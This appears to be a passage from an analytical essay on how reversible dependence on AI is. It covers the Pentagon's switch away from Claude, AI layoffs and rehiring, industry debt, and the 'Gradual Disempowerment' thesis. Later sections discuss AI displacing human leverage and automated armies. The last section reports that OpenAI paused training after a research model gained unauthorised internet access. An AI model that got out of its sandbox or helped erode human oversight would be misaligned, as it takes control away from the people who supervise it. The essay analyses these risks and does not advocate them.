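In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

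The removal went faster than the contractor had feared. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that he called the change "great" and said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say otherwise. The department had stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about seven months after the order and more than a month after the deadline, and nobody explained the delay (Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026)).

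Switching models also causes problems that the timetable doesn't reflect. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that users learn by trial and error where a model goes wrong. After a switch, they keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, in a separate case, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two courts disagreed about the punishment, but neither gave Anthropic a right to remain a supplier, which is roughly the kind of right the European powers had claimed in the Ottoman Empire.

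The department changed suppliers, though, and kept using AI. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. The Nizam of Hyderabad also changed suppliers in 1798, but ended up with only one, while the Pentagon has several. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model can fall behind.

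The return to Excel is the only evidence of what the department would have lost by leaving AI. Its staff could still do the work that way, only more slowly. But Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year, and people mostly used it as a chatbot on top of older software. A department that had cut its analysts would have had nobody left to do the work in Excel.

### Going back to people

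Italy came slightly closer to leaving AI. On 31 March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many had found ways around the block, so the recovery is weak evidence of how they would have managed without AI. The ban also came four months after ChatGPT's launch, when hardly anyone had reorganised their work around it.

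Some companies that replaced people with AI have reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, as much work as 700 full-time staff, according to 虎嗅网's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese business article. The next year Klarna began recruiting people again, and its chief executive admitted that it had relied on the chatbot too much. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts because more customers rang its staff after its AI service started.

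Ford's AI tools and 900 cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. Over three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, who now find faults and retrain the AI (CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*). Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, adds that Ford wanted them to mentor younger staff and to get more out of AI. These companies all took back some of the work from AI but kept using it.

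Nobody knows how common such reversals are, because companies rarely announce them (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). The best-known figures come from Careerminds, a firm that helps employers with layoffs. In February 2026 it polled 600 human-resources staff who had carried out layoffs in the past year. Of the organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6 per cent had refilled more than half of those jobs and another 32.7 per cent had refilled between a quarter and a half (HCAMag, *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*). About half of the respondents said rehiring began within six months, and nearly a third said it had cost more than the cuts had saved (The HR Digest).

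Careerminds stands to gain when employers worry about handling layoffs badly, and rates of rehiring or regret in other surveys are closer to a third (TechSpot). Even by Careerminds' figures, a large share of the jobs did not come back.

Still, if the figures are roughly right, many firms can currently afford to take work back, probably mainly because they do it soon after the layoff. Six months later, the people who did the job are still in the labour market and still know how to do it, so the skill survives outside the firm. A firm that waited twenty years would be in the same position as the agency that had to make Fogbank again.

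Even firms that rehire quickly face problems. Bussewitz quotes Brooks Holtom, a professor of management, and other experts who say that companies often keep poor records of how their staff do routine work such as bookkeeping. Former employees who are willing to come back are asking for more money, although the Chinese article mentions one who was rehired after six weeks at 40 per cent less. The jobs that return also tend to go to experienced people. TechSpot warns that people looking for entry-level work may still not find it, which would leave fewer experienced people to rehire next time.

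### Who would resist leaving

AI has its own local beneficiaries, who at the Pentagon were the staff who liked Claude. One technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. This resistance may have contributed to the missed deadline, but it didn't stop the removal. Staff who resisted could keep a better tool but risked their careers, and one official said that nobody wanted to end theirs over this.

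Ordinary users had more success against OpenAI in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Users protested online, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own account only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's huge audience, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

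The protest shows how attached people can become to an AI system within about a year. Unlike in the historical cases, the holder was withdrawing and the users wanted it to stay. They couldn't keep the model because OpenAI had never released it for download. They had influence only as long as OpenAI thought it worth keeping them happy.

AI firms also fund political groups directly. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate AI rules in each American state, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up political funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore less united on regulation than the treaty powers were on their privileges, but none of these firms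 wants customers to stop buying AI.

Public opinion leans the other way. In a poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject; CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and polluted air (Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

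These votes fit Olson's theory fairly well, even though the firms had far more money at stake than any single voter. People who live beside a planned data centre would bear a large part of its costs, so they have a reason to organise. The 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast are spread across the country, and few of them would gain enough from a slowdown to campaign for one.

The measures were also about data centre buildings. A town that turns away a data centre gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents and employers can still use AI that runs elsewhere. We still don't know how people would vote on a measure that made them give up the AI they use.

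### Who owes whom

The governments of Egypt and the Ottoman Empire borrowed money and pledged their taxes as security. In the AI boom, the holders do most of the borrowing. The same Next Web article reports that construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

Separate companies owe some of the debt. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, set up a $27 billion venture to build a data centre in Louisiana. Bond investors lent most of the money, and Meta rents the site on a lease it can leave after four years. Meta has promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value if it leaves early.

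| Borrower | Lender | What the lender can claim after a default |
|---|---|---|
| A technology company that issues bonds | Bond investors | The company's earnings and assets |
| A venture that owns a data centre | Bond investors, banks and private funds | The rent, the building and its equipment |
| An AI developer with a long contract for computing | The company that runs the computers | The payments due under the contract |
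| Egypt in 1876 | European bondholders | The taxes of its most productive provinces |

None of the lenders in the first three rows has a claim on public revenue. If the Louisiana venture failed, its creditors could take the building, but they couldn't take over the state's sales tax. The users also owe the AI firms nothing beyond their subscriptions and contracts. A hospital that borrowed to install an AI system would owe a bank, which wouldn't care whether the hospital kept the system as long as it repaid the loan.

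The public could also end up paying indirectly. The electricity company Entergy is building three gas-fired power stations for the Louisiana site. Meta has agreed to pay for them for 15 years, but such plants usually run for at least 30. If Meta leaves after that, Entergy's other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. This is closer to the Hawaiian case, because the host community builds something that is worth much less without one customer.

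The counter-argument is that private debts become public when a government can't let the borrower fail. Ireland had pledged nothing to its banks' creditors before the crisis, but in September 2008 it guaranteed the banks' debts. It spent about €64 billion rescuing them, and in 2010 it had to borrow €67.5 billion from European governments and the International Monetary Fund, which set conditions on its taxes and spending.

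A collapse in AI investment could hurt people besides the lenders. A few technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index, so many pensions depend on them. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI chips. She withdrew the remark after an outcry, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other firms would replace any that failed.

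Sacks may have been right about a single firm. Even if he was wrong, a rescue would not obviously make it harder to take work back from AI. When the telecoms company Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, its cables kept carrying traffic under new owners. A failed AI firm's data centres would probably also keep running under new owners, perhaps at lower prices. Governments also often receive shares in the companies they rescue, as the United States did with the insurer AIG in 2008.

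Debt is more likely to matter before a crash than after one. Later that November, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. A government that believes this will hesitate to restrict AI even if it owes the industry nothing. It is then more like the Qing, who kept the foreign customs inspectors for the revenue, than like Egypt.

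### The gradual disempowerment argument

Customers can change supplier and firms can rehire because other suppliers and people who know the work still exist. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if that stopped being true. They argue that AI could replace people step by step until humanity suffers an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

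They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this. They concede that these systems have also produced slavery-like trades and genocide, so their argument needs only the modest claim that people have so far been able to push back.

The next premise is that people push back in two ways. They vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed protects people more than voting does, and that we overlook this protection because we have never lived without it.

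Their main evidence is the rentier state, a government that can ignore its citizens because it is funded by oil or similar income instead of their taxes. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that oil had made countries less democratic since the 1970s. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and remained one, which suggests that a state with strong institutions can stay democratic even when it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its government offices and army.

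If AI did that work too, people would lose influence in both ways. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who can manage without the strikers. Robinson thought foreign rule ended when its local intermediaries stopped cooperating, but refusing to cooperate works only if the rulers need the intermediaries. The sailors who mutinied in Bombay in 1946 would have mattered much less to a navy that could sail without a crew.

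Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do, since a company that profits by harming the public has sometimes had to find staff willing to help. That would make the outcome worse, but it doesn't explain why it would be permanent.

The claim that the systems affect one another explains that better. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to support everyone. People then rely on the state for their income, while the state no longer needs their taxes, so solving the economic problem has given the state power over its citizens. Companies can also use the money they make from AI to influence laws and public opinion. If the economy, culture and the state all drift in the same direction, people lose the ability to control resources or influence what happens.

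The argument has three separate reasons why this would be hard to undo:

- **The means of correcting it disappear.** People have been able to strike, refuse orders or, in the last resort, revolt. Automated police and armies could make all of these useless.
- **People stop learning the work in advance.** Firms and students invest less in any skill they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The cost of going back therefore rises before the AI has even arrived.
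- **Any limit on AI is expensive to keep.** A country that restricts AI gives up some of its benefits, so firms look for ways around the rules, and countries without such rules pull ahead.

There is some evidence for anticipatory disinvestment, since American firms have been employing fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, though for a mixture of reasons. The argument about lost means of correction would be the most serious if it held, but it is a forecast that nobody can yet test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, but they give no figures for how far the process has gone. They think intervention is still possible but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

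### Objections to it

Competition between suppliers reduces the risk that a single company will end up in control, because customers can leave an AI firm that abuses its position, as the Pentagon did. It does little to prevent dependence on AI of any kind, which is what concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Competition also makes AI cheaper, which widens the gap between its price and the cost of going back to people. In the hospital example, if competition cut the price of the AI from 1 million to half a million, the cost of leaving it would rise to 6.5 million a year.

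Another objection is that AI firms have no military force to use against a government that bans their products, whereas Britain could bombard Alexandria. Every government that now uses AI could outlaw it and send in the police. Force explains much of why the historical concessions lasted, so its absence here is a real reason for optimism. In China and Turkey, foreign privileges collapsed once their holders could no longer enforce them.

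In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the state acquires an automated army, so the firms don't need military force of their own. Citizens who wanted to take power back would face the state's force. This danger differs from the one in the historical cases, and there is little evidence about it so far. In early 2026, according to Kahn, the Pentagon had not connected Claude to anything that could fire a weapon.

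The objection that I find hardest to answer on their behalf is that dependence can leave people better off.

Irreversibility matters only if people later want to reverse something. Hardly anyone in a rich country could grow their own food or do without electricity, and few regard this as a disaster. The permanent grant described earlier brought a gain of 10 at first, then either another 10 or a loss of 60. It was a bad bargain because the chance of the loss was 0.3. If that chance were 0.05, the grant would be worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 16.5, and even a ruler who could never withdraw it should make it.

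The answer depends on the size of the loss as well as its odds. With the same chance of 0.05 and a loss of 1,000, the grant would be worth −30.5. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in human extinction, which would be a loss of that kind. Farmers and power companies also need their customers and employ people who can strike, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that protection. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely and how bad the loss would be, and nobody has measured either.

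### OpenAI's pause

AI firms can still stop some work quickly. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

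OpenAI stopped for eleven days while its rivals carried on, which counts against the idea that competition already makes stopping impossible. It is weaker evidence about taking work back, because the paused models were still in development. The public was not yet relying on them, and the pause mostly hurt the company itself. Persia's tobacco monopoly was easy to cancel for a similar reason, as the merchants it was meant to replace were still in business. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a much older model that people were already using, it reversed the decision within days.
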